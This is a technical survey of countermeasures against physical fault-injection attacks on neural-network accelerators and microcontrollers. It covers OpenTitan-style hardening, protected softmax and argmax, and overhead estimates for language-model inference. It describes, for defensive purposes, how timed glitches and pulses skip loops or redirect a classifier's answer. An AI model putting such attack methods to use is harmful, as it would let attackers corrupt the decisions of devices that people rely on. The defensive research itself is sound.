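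Retries can leak information through their timing. In the attack by Hector and colleagues, the attacker could tell from a delay that the targeted bit had been 0, even though the final answer was correct. The chip could hide the delay by always reserving enough time for a retry. Reserving time to repeat every tile would double the running time, but reserving time to repeat a few tiles at the end of each layer would add much less. The smaller reserve would hide retries only as long as the attacker couldn't cause more of them than it allowed.

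Recomputation doesn't help if the weights or instructions are still damaged, as they may have been on the Intel stick. According to *FooBaR* (2021), a standard remedy for damaged weights is to restore the model from secure storage after an integrity check fails. A chip that keeps failing should therefore reload the model before it tries again. With the 7-gigabyte model and memory speed from the earlier example, reading the weights once takes 0.35 seconds, so a moving car needs another source of answers during the reload.

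A safe fallback avoids that wait, but which fallback is safe depends on the device. A lock can stay shut, and a phone can ask for a PIN instead of a fingerprint. A car might slow down and rely on simpler sensors, but stopping suddenly on a motorway could cause an accident. The fallback also has to run on a processor that the same disturbance is unlikely to affect.

Quarantine takes a suspect chip out of service until someone has tested it. This suits a data centre with spare chips, where the operator can also look for signs of tampering.

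| Response | Delay in the examples | Denial-of-service risk |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold one answer | 33 milliseconds until the next picture at 30 pictures a second | High if the attacker can disturb every picture |
| Recompute a tile | 0.26 microseconds | Low for occasional faults, higher if the attacker can keep disturbing the chip |
| Recompute a layer | 66 microseconds | As above, but each fault wastes more work |
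| Reload the model | At least 0.35 seconds | A few faults a second can stop all useful work |
| Fall back to a safe action | Depends on the device | The attacker can force the device into its limited mode |
| Quarantine the chip | Minutes to days | One alarm can remove a chip that other customers are using |

Someone holding the device gains little from forcing it to stop because cutting the power is simpler, as Breier and colleagues point out in their number-format study. A customer on a shared chip can't cut the power, so a strict response to alarms would give that customer a new way to harm others. In the GPU memory attack by Lin and colleagues, each double bit flip stopped every program until someone reset the GPU. Automatically erasing keys or weights is therefore a poor choice for a shared chip unless the operator can quickly restore them.

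### False alarms in a large fleet

A response that works on one chip may be impractical on thousands. Suppose each chip has one false alarm a year and 10,000 chips work on a single job, such as training a large model. The chips together have about 27 false alarms a day. If every alarm stops the job, the job stops about every 53 minutes.

The time lost to an interruption depends on how the job restarts. If the job saves its progress every 30 minutes, each interruption loses 15 minutes of work on average. If restarting takes another 10 minutes, 27 interruptions a day would waste more than 11 hours. Reducing them to one a month would require each chip to raise a false alarm only about once every 833 years. Recomputing a tile 27 times a day instead would take about 7 microseconds in total.

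Permanently disabling a chip after one alarm may be reasonable for a smart card, but it would be even worse for an accelerator. If false alarms occur independently, about 63% of the chips would have at least one within a year.

An operator could let each chip retry after isolated alarms and quarantine it only after three in one day. If false alarms were independent and averaged one per chip per year, this rule would wrongly quarantine about one chip across the whole fleet every 80 years. In practice, false alarms may cluster, because a faulty power supply or a demanding new model could affect the same chips repeatedly. The operator would therefore have to check the estimate against measurements.

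An attacker who knows the threshold could stay below it by causing only two alarms a day. At that rate, the 20,480 faults needed for the last layer of ResNet-50 would take about 28 years if the chip detected all of them. The threshold gives much less protection against an attacker who needs only one wrong answer. To stop that attack, the chip has to withhold or correct the result after the first alarm, even if the chip stays in service.

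## Protecting control logic and the final decision

A single fault in the control logic or output stage usually does more damage than one in a multiply-accumulate unit, so an attacker who needs only one wrong answer will look there. A wrong product disturbs one sum, but a wrong loop counter can end a layer early, a wrong value in a configuration register can distort every later result, and a fault in the output stage can replace the answer. A fault in the root of trust can let the chip start with altered firmware.

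The control logic and the final decision step do little arithmetic and take up little area, so designers can protect them with methods that would add far too much overhead across the whole array. Safe-NEureka, for example, has three copies of its control logic but only duplicates its arithmetic.

### The effect of one skipped instruction

In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) ran a small classifier for pictures of clothing on a 32-bit microcontroller. They used electromagnetic pulses and a laser to make the processor skip single instructions. The pulses worked only over an area of 200 by 100 micrometres, about 0.1% of the chip.

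The network's first layer applies 32 filters one after another. After each filter, a branch instruction sends the processor back to the start of the loop. If a pulse makes the processor skip that branch, the loop ends and the remaining filters never run.

| Fault | Accuracy (77% without a fault) |
|---|---|
| Loop ends at the first filter | About 10%, the level of random guessing |
| Loop ends at the 17th filter | Little change in simulation |
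| Wrong bias in one neuron | 26% to 41% with the laser, 35% to 56% with pulses |
| Activation function stops replacing negative numbers with zero | 74% with the laser, 61% with pulses |

When the loop ended at one of the first filters, the network often repeated its answer to the previous picture, because the memory still held that picture's results and the later layers processed them. With a face-recognition door lock, an intruder could follow an authorised person and be let in on that person's result. Gaine and colleagues recommend clearing the memory between pictures. This prevents the repeated answer, but the network's answer will still be wrong.

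The microcontroller's program sent the researchers a signal to time each pulse, which a real attacker wouldn't have. They suggest that an attacker could use the chip's electromagnetic emissions instead, because loops produce a recognisable pattern. They also simulated the attack on a program that uses ARM's standard neural network library, where skipping one instruction gave 98 of 100 pictures the same label.

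A couple of comparisons per neuron can catch some of these faults. In simulations of four neurons, limiting the affected values to between −2,048 and 2,048 restored the original accuracy. However, this method misses wrong values within those limits.

### States many bits apart

An accelerator's control sequencer is usually a state machine, a circuit that stores its current step as a number and moves to the next when certain signals arrive. If the steps "idle", "load weights" and "compute" are numbered 00, 01 and 10, one flipped bit can start a computation before the weights are ready or send the sequencer back to idle halfway through a layer.

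OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, is a well-documented example of how security chips avoid this. Google uses it in its Titan security chips, and lowRISC's *OpenTitan's pre-silicon security simulation and verification* explains that its designers assume an attacker with physical access. OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines* recommend spreading a few valid states among many invalid ones. For the three steps above, a designer could choose:

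```
idle          001011
load weights  110001
compute       011100
```

Any two of these patterns differ in four bits, so flipping up to three bits cannot turn one valid state into another. Each pattern contains three ones, and a small circuit can check this on every clock cycle. The all-zeros and all-ones values, which attackers can force most easily, are both invalid.

OpenTitan's AES circuit encodes its states so that any two differ in at least three bits, as Vogel describes in *[aes] Use sparse encodings for FSMs, trigger alert for invalid states*. If one of its state machines enters an invalid state, the circuit raises an alarm and stops until someone resets it. The more common defence is to build several copies of the state machine and take a vote. But Nasahl, Unterguggenberger and colleagues point out that each extra copy protects against only one more fault, so the method takes a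 lot of extra hardware to withstand an attacker who can inject several.

Widely spaced state codes don't help if a fault hits the signal that advances the sequencer. If a one-bit "layer finished" signal flips too early, the sequencer moves from one valid state to another, so such signals need several bits too.

OpenTitan's software does the same for yes-or-no values. In OpenTitan's *Software APIs*, they have these patterns:

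```
true   11100111001
false  00111010100
```

The bit patterns for "true" and "false" differ in eight of their eleven bits, and inverting every bit of one doesn't produce the other. The program has to treat any other value as a fault. A randomly scrambled value would match the pattern for "true" about one time in 2,048, whereas in the electronic wallet that Barbu and colleagues described, almost any value counted as true.

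### Configuration registers

Before an accelerator runs a layer, software writes the layer's size, memory addresses and rounding settings into configuration registers. A wrong bit in one of them can corrupt the result for every image until software rewrites the register. This may explain some of the lasting failures of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2. Kučerák and colleagues found that 18% to 31% of single pulses at the device's most sensitive spots caused wrong answers without any error message.

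OpenTitan protects important settings with shadow registers, which hold a second copy. The code in OpenTitan's *Line Coverage for Instance*, a test report, shows how they work:

1. Software writes the new value. The chip stores it in a staging register with every bit inverted, and the setting doesn't change yet.
2. Software writes the value again. If the two writes match, the chip updates the main register and copies the inverted value into the shadow register. If they differ, it ignores the write and reports an error.
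3. The chip keeps comparing the two registers. If they are no longer exact opposites, it raises an alarm and refuses further changes until a reset.

An accelerator with 1,000 such registers of 32 bits each would need about 8 kilobytes of extra storage, which is very little compared with its weight buffers. The comparison also works while the chip is idle, which is when some of the harmful pulses struck the Intel stick. It can't detect a wrong value that software writes twice, so the compiled program still needs an authentication tag.

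Design tools can remove this protection without the designer noticing. A tool that converts a circuit description into gates may treat a register's inverted copy as redundant and merge the two to save area. OpenTitan's guidelines therefore call for marking these registers so that the tool does not change them.

### Checking that every step ran

Software compilers cause the same problem. A programmer who wants to test a decision twice might write:

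```
if state is PRODUCTION
    if state is not PRODUCTION: stop
    continue starting up
```

The compiler deletes the second test because, without a fault, that test can never fail. OpenTitan's *hardened.h* provides a function called *launder32* that returns its input unchanged but prevents the compiler from inferring anything about the result. If the programmer applies it to the value in the first test, the compiler keeps the second. The function works only with the LLVM compiler, so other compilers need their own version.

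The second test in OpenTitan is also harder to skip than an ordinary one. It consists of two branches with opposite conditions, separated by an illegal instruction that halts the program. If the processor skips the first branch, it reaches the illegal instruction. If a fault makes the first branch jump when it shouldn't, the second branch sends the processor back to the illegal instruction.

To catch an early exit from a loop, OpenTitan's software checks afterwards that the loop ran the expected number of times. This check would catch the skipped branch in the experiment by Gaine and colleagues. But they also describe a fault that makes the processor repeat the instruction that increases the loop counter. The loop then skips a filter, but the counter still ends at 32, so a check of its final value passes. In their simulations, skipping one filter reduced accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

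A method from Yan (2024), in *Reliability Solutions*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, would catch both faults. OpenTitan uses it to make sure that a program compares all eight parts of a hash. Adapted to the filter loop, it looks like this:

```
tally = 0
for each filter k from 0 to 31
    compute filter k
    tally = tally XOR share[k]
if tally is not EXPECTED: stop
```

Each filter has a fixed number, called a share, and the designer calculates the expected tally in advance by XORing all 32 shares. With only three filters and the shares 0110, 1011 and 0001, the expected tally is 1100. If the loop ends after two filters, the tally is 1101, and if it skips the second, the tally is 0111. The program should update the tally at the end of the filter routine. Otherwise, a fault could skip the routine but not the update.

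The amount of added computation depends on which loops the designer checks. If the first layer keeps the image's size of 28 by 28 positions, its 32 filters produce 25,088 sums of nine products each. Updating a tally once per filter adds almost no work. Updating it after every sum would add several instructions to every nine multiplications, and Gaine and colleagues warn that so many local checks could slow a network down too much. They think control-flow integrity, which checks that a program follows one of its permitted paths, is more promising.

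OpenTitan's *cfi.h* does this with a counter for each important function. Suppose a function's counter has the starting constant 66 and rises by 90 at each step. The calling function sets it to 156, and the function's three steps raise it to 246, 336 and 426. Each step checks the counter's value before raising it, and the calling function checks for 426 at the end. If a fault skips the second step, the third finds 246 instead of 336 and halts the program. An accelerator could use the same scheme to check that it ran every layer in order.

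An even simpler check is to count instructions. OpenTitan's arithmetic coprocessor counts the instructions it runs, and for programs that always take the same path, OpenTitan compares the total with the expected number. Many neural networks also follow a fixed schedule, so an accelerator could count its commands and check the total once per picture. An early loop exit would change the total, but a fault that replaced one command with another wouldn't.

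### Softmax loops

Classifiers often use softmax to turn their scores into probabilities. The usual program loops over the classes twice, first to compute and sum the exponentials of the scores, then to divide each exponential by the total.

*A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes an attack that ends the first loop after one class. The total is then a single exponential, so dividing by it gives the first class a probability of 1, while the other classes keep their initial zeros. On a microcontroller that read handwritten digits, clock glitches lowered accuracy from 97.74% to 9.77%, because the network classified almost every digit as 0. Voltage glitches lowered it to 12.51% but made the device stop responding more often.

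The proposed defence checks the loop count after each loop and that the probabilities add up to 1. The second check misses this attack if the program reuses the stored exponentials, because the probabilities are then one 1 and nine zeros, which still add up to 1. The second loop therefore has to compute the exponentials again. The table shows this for three classes with scores of 1, 3 and 0.

| Case | Outputs | Sum |
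|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.114, 0.844, 0.042 | 1 |
| First loop ends early, stored exponentials | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| First loop ends early, recomputed exponentials | 1, 7.389, 0.368 | 8.757 |
| Second score changes from 3 to 0 before softmax | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 1 |

In the last row, the answer changes from the second class to the first, but the probabilities still sum to 1 because softmax makes any set of scores add up to 1. The check also misses a fault that swaps two probabilities after softmax.

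In the experiments, the combined checks caught every glitch attack on softmax and didn't reduce accuracy on undisturbed pictures. The program tests whether the sum is exactly 1, but in other implementations rounding can produce 0.99999994 and stop the device without an attack, so a designer should allow a small tolerance. An optimising compiler may also delete the loop-count checks, because it can prove that a loop which runs until *k* reaches 10 always ends with *k* = 10.

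### Choosing the highest score

A chip that needs only the winning class can skip softmax and use argmax, which finds the position of the highest score:

```
best = 0
for k = 1 to 9
    if score[k] > score[best]: best = k
```

The loop compares the classes in a fixed order, so an attacker can tell when each class is compared. In *Precision Strike* (2025), Malik, Aydin and Aysu attacked this step on an FPGA accelerator with a grid of multiply-accumulate units. One clock glitch during the right comparison made the circuit skip a chosen class, with a success rate of 80% to 87%. The scores didn't change, and images of other classes kept their correct labels. Hommes and colleagues clarify that the attacker can choose which class to suppress but not which one replaces it.

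Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Shuffled-ArgMax*, also gave the attacker that choice. Their target was a microcontroller that read handwritten digits. Its power consumption showed when each pass of the loop began and when the program found a new highest score. They used these signals to time two voltage glitches and could redirect the answer to any of the other classes.

In their defence, the program goes through the classes in random order, checks that the loop ran completely and verifies the decision a second time. An earlier poster by the group, *Cracking the AI Nut*, used the Fisher–Yates shuffle for the random order. The shuffle goes through a list from the end and swaps each entry with a randomly chosen one at or before its position, which makes every order equally likely. With the classes shuffled, an attacker may still see in the power trace that the fifth comparison found a new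 highest score, but not which class it belonged to.

Under the same attack setting, the defence cut the rate of successful redirection from 56.92% to 0%. Random order alone probably wouldn't achieve that. If an attack has to hit the turns of two particular classes out of ten, a fixed pair of glitches will still do so in the right order once in 90 attempts on average. The loop check and the repeated decision have to catch those successful hits.

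The abstract describes the runtime overhead as small compared with the whole inference but gives no figure. It also reports no test against an attacker who adapts to the defence, for example by adding a third glitch to disturb the second decision. The 0% result is therefore good evidence that the defence stops the original attack, but weak evidence that it would stop a determined laboratory.

Random delays work on the same principle, and OpenTitan's guidelines recommend them around sensitive operations. If a chip waits a random 0 to 99 clock cycles before its decision, a glitch that must hit one particular cycle will do so about once in 100 attempts. Neither delays nor random order detects attacks, so a patient attacker will eventually succeed unless other checks raise alarms and the chip counts them.

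Accelerators can also randomise the order in which they compute the scores. Ordoñez and Yang (2024) propose doing this in the last fully connected layer and recomputing only its most important outputs. In their tests on three image networks under clock-glitch attacks, the method recovered 90% to 95% of the original accuracy, added less than 1.61% to the running time and needed no extra storage.

### One glitch in the processor pipeline

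All the software checks so far assume that one glitch affects only one instruction. *Software Fault Resistance is Futile* argues that this assumption is wrong because a processor works on several instructions at once, finishing one while it decodes the next and fetches another.

His example is a program that loads a value twice, compares the copies and branches to an error routine if they differ. At two moments, the processor holds these instructions:

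| Clock cycle | Fetching | Decoding | Further along |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Comparison | Second load | First load |
| 4 | Branch to error routine | Comparison | Both loads |

A glitch in cycle 2 can both send the first load's value to the wrong register and turn the comparison into an instruction that does nothing. A glitch in cycle 4 can both corrupt the loaded value and cancel the branch. Either way, the same glitch causes the error and disables the check. Schaumont reports that his team broke several published defences like this, including one with a formal proof of correctness that was valid only for the kinds of fault it assumed.

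This attack is harder when the check runs long after the computation. If the program checks a loop count thousands of cycles later, that check isn't in the pipeline when the glitch strikes. A second glitch could still hit the final comparison.

Hardware countermeasures move the check out of the processor and into a separate circuit, which can count completed layers and block the output if the total is wrong. Some designs also encrypt program code so that an unexpected jump produces meaningless instructions. *SCRAMBLE-CFI* (2023), a hardware scheme for OpenTitan, assumes an attacker who can cause one or more faults with glitches, electromagnetic pulses or a laser. It notes that with control-flow integrity, an attacker might still run sensitive code before the check detects the jump. This delay matters less for an accelerator's output, because the chip can withhold it until every check has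 finished.

A separate circuit shares the chip's supply voltage, so a strong glitch can disturb it as well. For that case, OpenTitan's guidelines suggest that logic that grants permission should do a lot of work within one clock cycle, so that a glitch makes it fail and the permission never arrives. Logic that refuses permission should come directly after a register and contain few gates, so that the refusal returns on the next cycle. In an accelerator, the signal that releases the answer could follow the first rule and the alarm the second. The guidelines also recommend watching for acknowledgements that arrive without a request. For example, a "finished" signal from an array that nobody started means that something has disturbed the chip.

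### Correct decisions about wrong scores

A perfectly protected argmax still picks the wrong class if it receives the wrong scores. If a fault in an early layer lowers the score for "cat" from 7.2 to 2.0 and "dog" stays at 3.1, the chip will output "dog" even if it compares the scores in random order, counts every pass and repeats the decision three times. The backdoor of Hommes and colleagues would get past these countermeasures in the same way.

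Most known attacks also target steps before the decision. Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier lines of work on physical fault attacks against neural networks, and only four of them target softmax or argmax. Hardening the output stage removes an easy way to choose or suppress a particular answer, but it doesn't replace the checks on weights and arithmetic.

### Data-centre chips

The root of trust transfers most directly from smart cards to accelerators. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* is an open-source design for the root of trust inside data-centre processors, GPUs and other accelerators. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project, according to a 2025 presentation by CHIPS Alliance. Its threat model covers voltage, clock and electromagnetic attacks but excludes those that require opening the package. It lists repeated decisions, error checks and environmental monitoring as protection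 against glitches.

Caliptra's start-up code also uses widely spaced values. According to the CHIPS Alliance start-up specification, one of its signature checks returns a 32-bit pattern of alternating ones and zeros for success and the inverse pattern for failure, so the two differ in every bit. However, a fault that inverts the whole word would turn failure into success, a weakness that OpenTitan's values avoid. The Caliptra project doesn't cover physical countermeasures, so two chips with the same Caliptra code can differ in how well they resist a glitch.

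A root of trust verifies firmware and settings, but it doesn't check each output of the network. Ordinary GPU code or the host processor may make the final decision, in which case a hardened output stage on the accelerator doesn't protect that decision. The designer has to harden whichever program makes it and add a checksum or tag to the scores sent to that program.

GPU code also differs from the microcontroller programs in these experiments. A GPU usually finds the highest score by comparing many pairs at once instead of looping through the classes one by one. An attacker would therefore have to time the fault differently, and the published success rates don't apply. Loop checks still work at a higher level, since the host can count the GPU programs it starts for each layer and confirm that all of them finished.

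Language models often choose the next token, a word or part of a word, at random according to its probability. Two fault-free runs can therefore give different results, so repeating the choice with a new random number would cause false alarms. The program can avoid this by saving the random number and reusing it for the check. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a random number of 0.62 falls between 0.5 and 0.8 and selects the second token. Any repetition with 0.62 must select the same token. As with Freivalds' check, the random number generator also needs protection, because a generator stuck at 0 would always select the first token.

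Repeating the choice of token takes very little computation. For a model with 7 billion weights and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a second pass through the scores adds about 0.002% to the number of operations. If the GPU makes the first choice and the host the second, a glitch on one chip is unlikely to corrupt both choices. With 16-bit scores, the GPU would have to send the host 256 kilobytes for each token it generates.

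## Area, time and energy costs compared on one workload

Running a language model's token selection twice adds almost no work, but running the whole model twice doubles the arithmetic. These differences are hard to see in published overhead percentages because each percentage is relative to a different chip. A fair comparison needs the same workload and chip for every defence.

### From a cipher block to a token

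A typical smart-card job is to encrypt one 16-byte block with AES-128, which takes ten rounds. Each round replaces all 16 bytes with entries from a table, so a block needs 160 replacements. A circuit that completes one round per clock cycle finishes in ten cycles. The AES circuit that Xuan and colleagues list uses 165 picojoules per block. Encrypting the block a second time uses another 165 picojoules, which is too little for a cardholder to notice.

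The workload is generating one token with a dense language model, which uses all 70 billion of its weights for every token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) counts two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, which gives about 140 billion operations. At 8 bits per weight, the accelerator also has to read 70 gigabytes of weights if it serves only one request.

This comparison assumes a chip like the H100, with a die of 800 square millimetres, a power limit of 700 watts, memory that delivers 3.35 terabytes per second and a peak speed of about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Reading the weights takes at least 20.9 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed. At full power, the chip would use 14.6 joules per token. It probably draws less while it waits for memory, so any given amount of extra energy would be a larger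 share of the real total than of 14.6 joules.

*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) also divides bytes by bandwidth to get the minimum time per token, but it includes the cache of earlier tokens. In Llama-3-70B, this cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token in 16-bit format. The estimates below ignore this cache, which would add 0.5% to the data read for a conversation of 1,000 tokens.

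### What each defence adds

The area and power that glitch sensors need depend on the number of supply domains and on how closely the sensors must be spaced to catch local pulses, but not on the size of the model. A thousand pairs of the monitors by He and colleagues would take up 0.9 square millimetres. At the 0.49 milliwatts per monitor measured in the older 65-nanometre process, they would use about 1 watt, or 0.02 joules per token.

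The area taken up by light sensors grows with the area they protect. At the 28% overhead of Matsuda and colleagues, sensors for the root of trust, control sequencer and output stage take up 2.8 square millimetres, compared with 224 square millimetres to cover the whole die.

Duplication repeats the arithmetic, which adds 140 billion operations per token. At the H100's peak speed and full power, these would use 0.05 joules. But if the second run fetches the weights again instead of reusing them on the chip, it takes another 20.9 milliseconds and uses up to 14.6 more joules, almost all of it for moving data.

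The overhead of a checksum grows with the side length of the matrices, so the circuit in *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) adds only one column of processing elements and one row of adders to the array. If every weight matrix in the model is 8,192 by 8,192, there are about 1,040 of them. With precomputed row sums, each check takes 8,192 multiply-accumulates and about as many additions, or 0.018% of the operations. The stored sums take 3 bytes each and add 26 megabytes, or 0.04% of the data read.

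The overhead of authentication tags grows with memory traffic. One 8-byte tag for every 4 kilobytes adds 137 megabytes per token, which takes 0.04 milliseconds to read. Computing the tags adds more overhead than reading them. If it takes one AES operation per 16 bytes, the chip has to perform 4.4 billion operations per token, while the smart card's entire workload is one. At 165 picojoules each, these operations use 0.72 joules, and decrypting the weights would double that. On these assumptions, checking the weights takes far more energy than repeating the arithmetic.

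The overhead of control hardening grows with the number of control steps, which is tiny by comparison. Counting each matrix multiplication takes about a thousand counter updates per token. In the accelerator of Tedeschi and colleagues, the hardened control logic takes up about 0.02 square millimetres more than the original. Adding the same area to each of an H100's 132 processor blocks would take 2.5 square millimetres. This is only a rough estimate, because a GPU's control logic is more complicated.

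| Defence | Overhead on small cipher circuits | Extra area on the large chip | Extra time per token | Extra energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pairs of glitch sensors | 0.058% area, 4.5% power | 0.11% | None | 0.02 J |
| Light sensors on 10 mm² | 28% area, 0.3% power | 0.35% | None | Under 0.001 J |
| Light sensors on the whole die | 28% area, 0.3% power | 28% | None | 0.04 J |
| Repeated arithmetic, weights read once | 67% to 104% area for a second circuit | Little | 0 to 0.07 ms | 0.05 J |
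| Repeated arithmetic, weights read twice | As above | Little | 20.9 ms | Up to 14.6 J |
| Checksums with stored row sums | 10% to 20% area for parity prediction | 0.4% of a 256 by 256 array | 0.01 ms | About 0.005 J |
| Tags on 4-kilobyte blocks | 50% more storage for an 8-byte tag on a 16-byte key | About 0.1% of the transistors | 0.04 ms | 0.7 J |
| Hardened control | Extra bits for a 4-bit round counter | About 0.3% | About 1,000 counter updates | Negligible |

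The figures for the large chip are estimates from operation counts and published circuits, and real software can be much slower. They also assume that the weights stay in external memory and that the chip checks them for every token. Checking them once per 100 tokens would reduce the energy for tags to 0.007 joules per token, but the chip could use a damaged weight for up to 100 tokens before detecting the damage.

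### The roofline argument

In the table, repeating the arithmetic takes almost no extra time because the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for weights. The roofline model, a standard way to estimate the speed of a program, describes this with one formula:

time = max(operations / peak speed, bytes / memory bandwidth).

If the chip overlaps reading and computing, the slower of the two sets the time. The ratio of operations to bytes, called arithmetic intensity, shows which is slower. A single request performs 2 operations per byte of 8-bit weights. The H100 can perform 591 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so its arithmetic units are busy only 1/295 of the time. Singh gets the same fraction for 16-bit weights, because the request's operations per byte and the chip's are both half as large.

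Serving several requests together raises the intensity, because the chip can use each weight for all of them. The table below repeats the calculation for larger batches, ignoring the cache of earlier tokens. A real server would need several chips for the larger ones, because the weights leave only 10 of the H100's 80 gigabytes free.

| Requests in the batch | Arithmetic time | Time per step | Time with all arithmetic repeated | Increase |
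|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 ms | 20.9 ms | 20.9 ms | 0% |
| 64 | 4.5 ms | 20.9 ms | 20.9 ms | 0% |
| 256 | 18.1 ms | 20.9 ms | 36.2 ms | 73% |
| 512 | 36.2 ms | 36.2 ms | 72.4 ms | 100% |

Repetition adds no time up to about 148 requests, and adds the full time of the repeated arithmetic from about 295. It doubles the energy for the arithmetic in every row. Operators already have a use for the idle units. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that operators form large batches to get more work out of each weight they load. An operator who fills the idle time with checks gives up some of that throughput.

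The time cost of repeating the arithmetic also changes within a single conversation. Before a model generates its first token, it processes the whole prompt in parallel. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it performs about 2,000 operations per byte of weights, so arithmetic limits the speed and repeating it doubles the time. During generation, long conversations make memory reads a larger share of the work, so repeating the arithmetic adds less time. Each request has its own cache, so a larger batch doesn't let the chip reuse that data. By Singh's count, the part of Llama-3-70B that reads the cache performs 8 operations per byte at any batch size.

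### Choosing a check for each layer

Kosaian and Rashmi (2021), in *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs*, turned this argument into a method. GPU arithmetic was speeding up much faster than GPU memory. Nvidia's P4 could perform 58 operations at 16-bit precision per byte read, while its successor, the T4, could perform 203. The layers of the image network ResNet-50 needed from 1 to 511 operations per byte, so some left most of the arithmetic units idle while others kept them busy.

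The first approach repeated every multiplication and kept a second set of results. This was slow even when the arithmetic units had time to spare, because the second set took up registers that the GPU needed to run other work in parallel. Adding the repeated products into a few shared registers solved that problem, but repeating the multiplications still took longer than computing a checksum.

They therefore compared two kinds of checksum. The usual kind covers a whole matrix and needs very little arithmetic, but it has to move partial sums through memory. The other kind works within a thread, the smallest unit of parallel work on a GPU:

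1. The thread loads its small piece of the inputs and weights, as it would without a check.
2. It adds up the columns of weights it has just loaded.
3. It multiplies its inputs by that sum as well as by the separate columns.
4. At the end, it compares the extra result with the sum of its ordinary results.

This check needs no extra memory reads. If a thread handles eight columns, the sum acts as a ninth column, so the thread does one-eighth more multiplications. Before deployment, the method times both checksums on each layer and keeps the faster one for that layer.

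On a T4, this reduced the extra time from 17% to 4.6% for a small video-analysis network and from 5.3% to 3.5% for the much larger Wide-ResNet-50. In tests on square matrices, the thread-level check had up to 6.5 times less overhead than the usual one when memory limited speed, but up to 14 times more when arithmetic did. Full repetition had over 70% overhead for the two largest matrices. Kosaian and Rashmi designed the method for one random error per multiplication and assumed that memory and control logic had their own protection, so only the timings, not the detection claims, are useful for an attack-resistant design.

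### Measurements on language models

More recent measurements confirm that token generation leaves arithmetic units idle, though less so than the formula suggests. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) profiled four language models on an H100. During the main matrix multiplications, the units were busy 6.5% to 12.7% of the time with one to eight requests. With 32 requests, they were busy about 72% of the time for one model, although the roofline estimate for that batch is only 11%. At that level, issuing every instruction twice would take more time than the units have left.

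Much of that activity is wasted because the H100's 16-bit matrix instructions process 64 rows at a time, and each request fills only one row during token generation. Siavashi and colleagues warn that rearranging the same work can't fill the empty rows. Software has to supply more rows, which could include redundant inputs. An ordinary second copy would pass through the same instruction at the same moment, so a glitch might cause the same fault in both copies. The random inputs of randomised self-reduction would be a better use of the empty rows. Two randomised copies need four rows, which still leaves 60 empty for a single request. Siavashi and colleagues didn't test redundant computation, and any comparison of results would have to tolerate rounding errors in the 16-bit floating-point format.

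*SPAD* (2025), which proposes separate chips for processing prompts and generating tokens, found that halving the number of cores in a simulated H100 increased the time per token by only 22%. Spatial redundancy, with half the cores running a second copy of the computation, might therefore slow token generation much less than it slows a cipher chip, if both halves shared each weight they loaded.

Checksums are slower in practice than the 0.018% of extra operations implies:

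- *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* measured 6% to 13% more time for checksums on Nvidia L40S GPUs, and under 5% for its simpler size check. The gap nearly disappeared with 64 requests.
- Gao, Hua and Chen (2026), in *V-ABFT*, report an average of 11.98% for checksums on Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator.
- Napolean and colleagues found no measurable cost on an H100 when the program computed the checksum inside the multiplication, where the data was already in registers.

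The test behind the last result couldn't reliably detect an overhead of a few per cent, since the version with the checksum ran 3% faster than the one without it on the largest matrices. Their separate randomised check slowed a complete model from 11.39 to 7.92 tokens per second, mostly because the prototype waited for the host computer after every multiplication. A better program could avoid much of that delay.

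### Why small-chip percentages don't scale

An overhead percentage depends as much on the baseline as on the defence. Song and colleagues' clock detector occupies 0.0048 square millimetres, which would add 2% to the area of Tedeschi and colleagues' satellite accelerator but almost nothing to a large die. The baseline also affects the overhead of hardened control, which accounts for roughly half of the satellite accelerator's 15% increase in area because that design has so little arithmetic for the control logic to manage.

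Even similar designs can be measured against different baselines, which partly explains why the extra area for duplicated AES circuits ranges from 67% to the 104% that Maji and colleagues list. The overhead of checksum hardware for language models also varies. *ReaLM* (2025) adds 1.42% to the area and 1.79% to the power. It saves energy by recomputing only when errors look large or frequent enough to harm the output, but the small errors that can reveal weights may go uncorrected. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) reports that a checksum for attention, the part of a language model that compares tokens with one another, adds 5.3% to the area and less than 1.9% to the energy.

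When a chip design moves to a smaller manufacturing process, the logic for tags and checksums shrinks with the rest of the circuitry, but the spacing of light sensors doesn't shrink at the same rate.

Area figures can also understate a design's overhead. The neural network chip of Maji and colleagues is 5.9% larger than an unprotected one but uses 37% more energy per multiply-accumulate. The satellite accelerator's area increases by only 15%, but in redundancy mode its energy efficiency falls by 53%, so each operation takes about 2.1 times as much energy. For sensors, area figures leave out the work of calibration.

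### Microcontrollers and small edge chips

The smallest devices have the least room for defences and are the easiest to steal. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys microcontrollers that run neural networks. A typical board in the survey has 640 kilobytes of memory and a 120-megahertz clock, while a phone has 8 gigabytes and 3.2 gigahertz. Huckelberry and colleagues conclude that the strongest common countermeasures are "too expensive for tinyML devices in terms of die area and computational overhead" (quoted by Halfacree in *Researchers Highlight Vulnerabilities and Security Concerns in Current Approaches to TinyML*). They add that the protection built into ordinary microcontrollers is weak.

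That conclusion is right about some defences, such as the lookup method from *SNIFF*, whose 65-kilobyte tables would each fill a tenth of the board's memory. The conclusion is less convincing as a general rule because the evidence on cost is still limited. The researchers themselves call for benchmarks of how security measures and small networks work together on such hardware.

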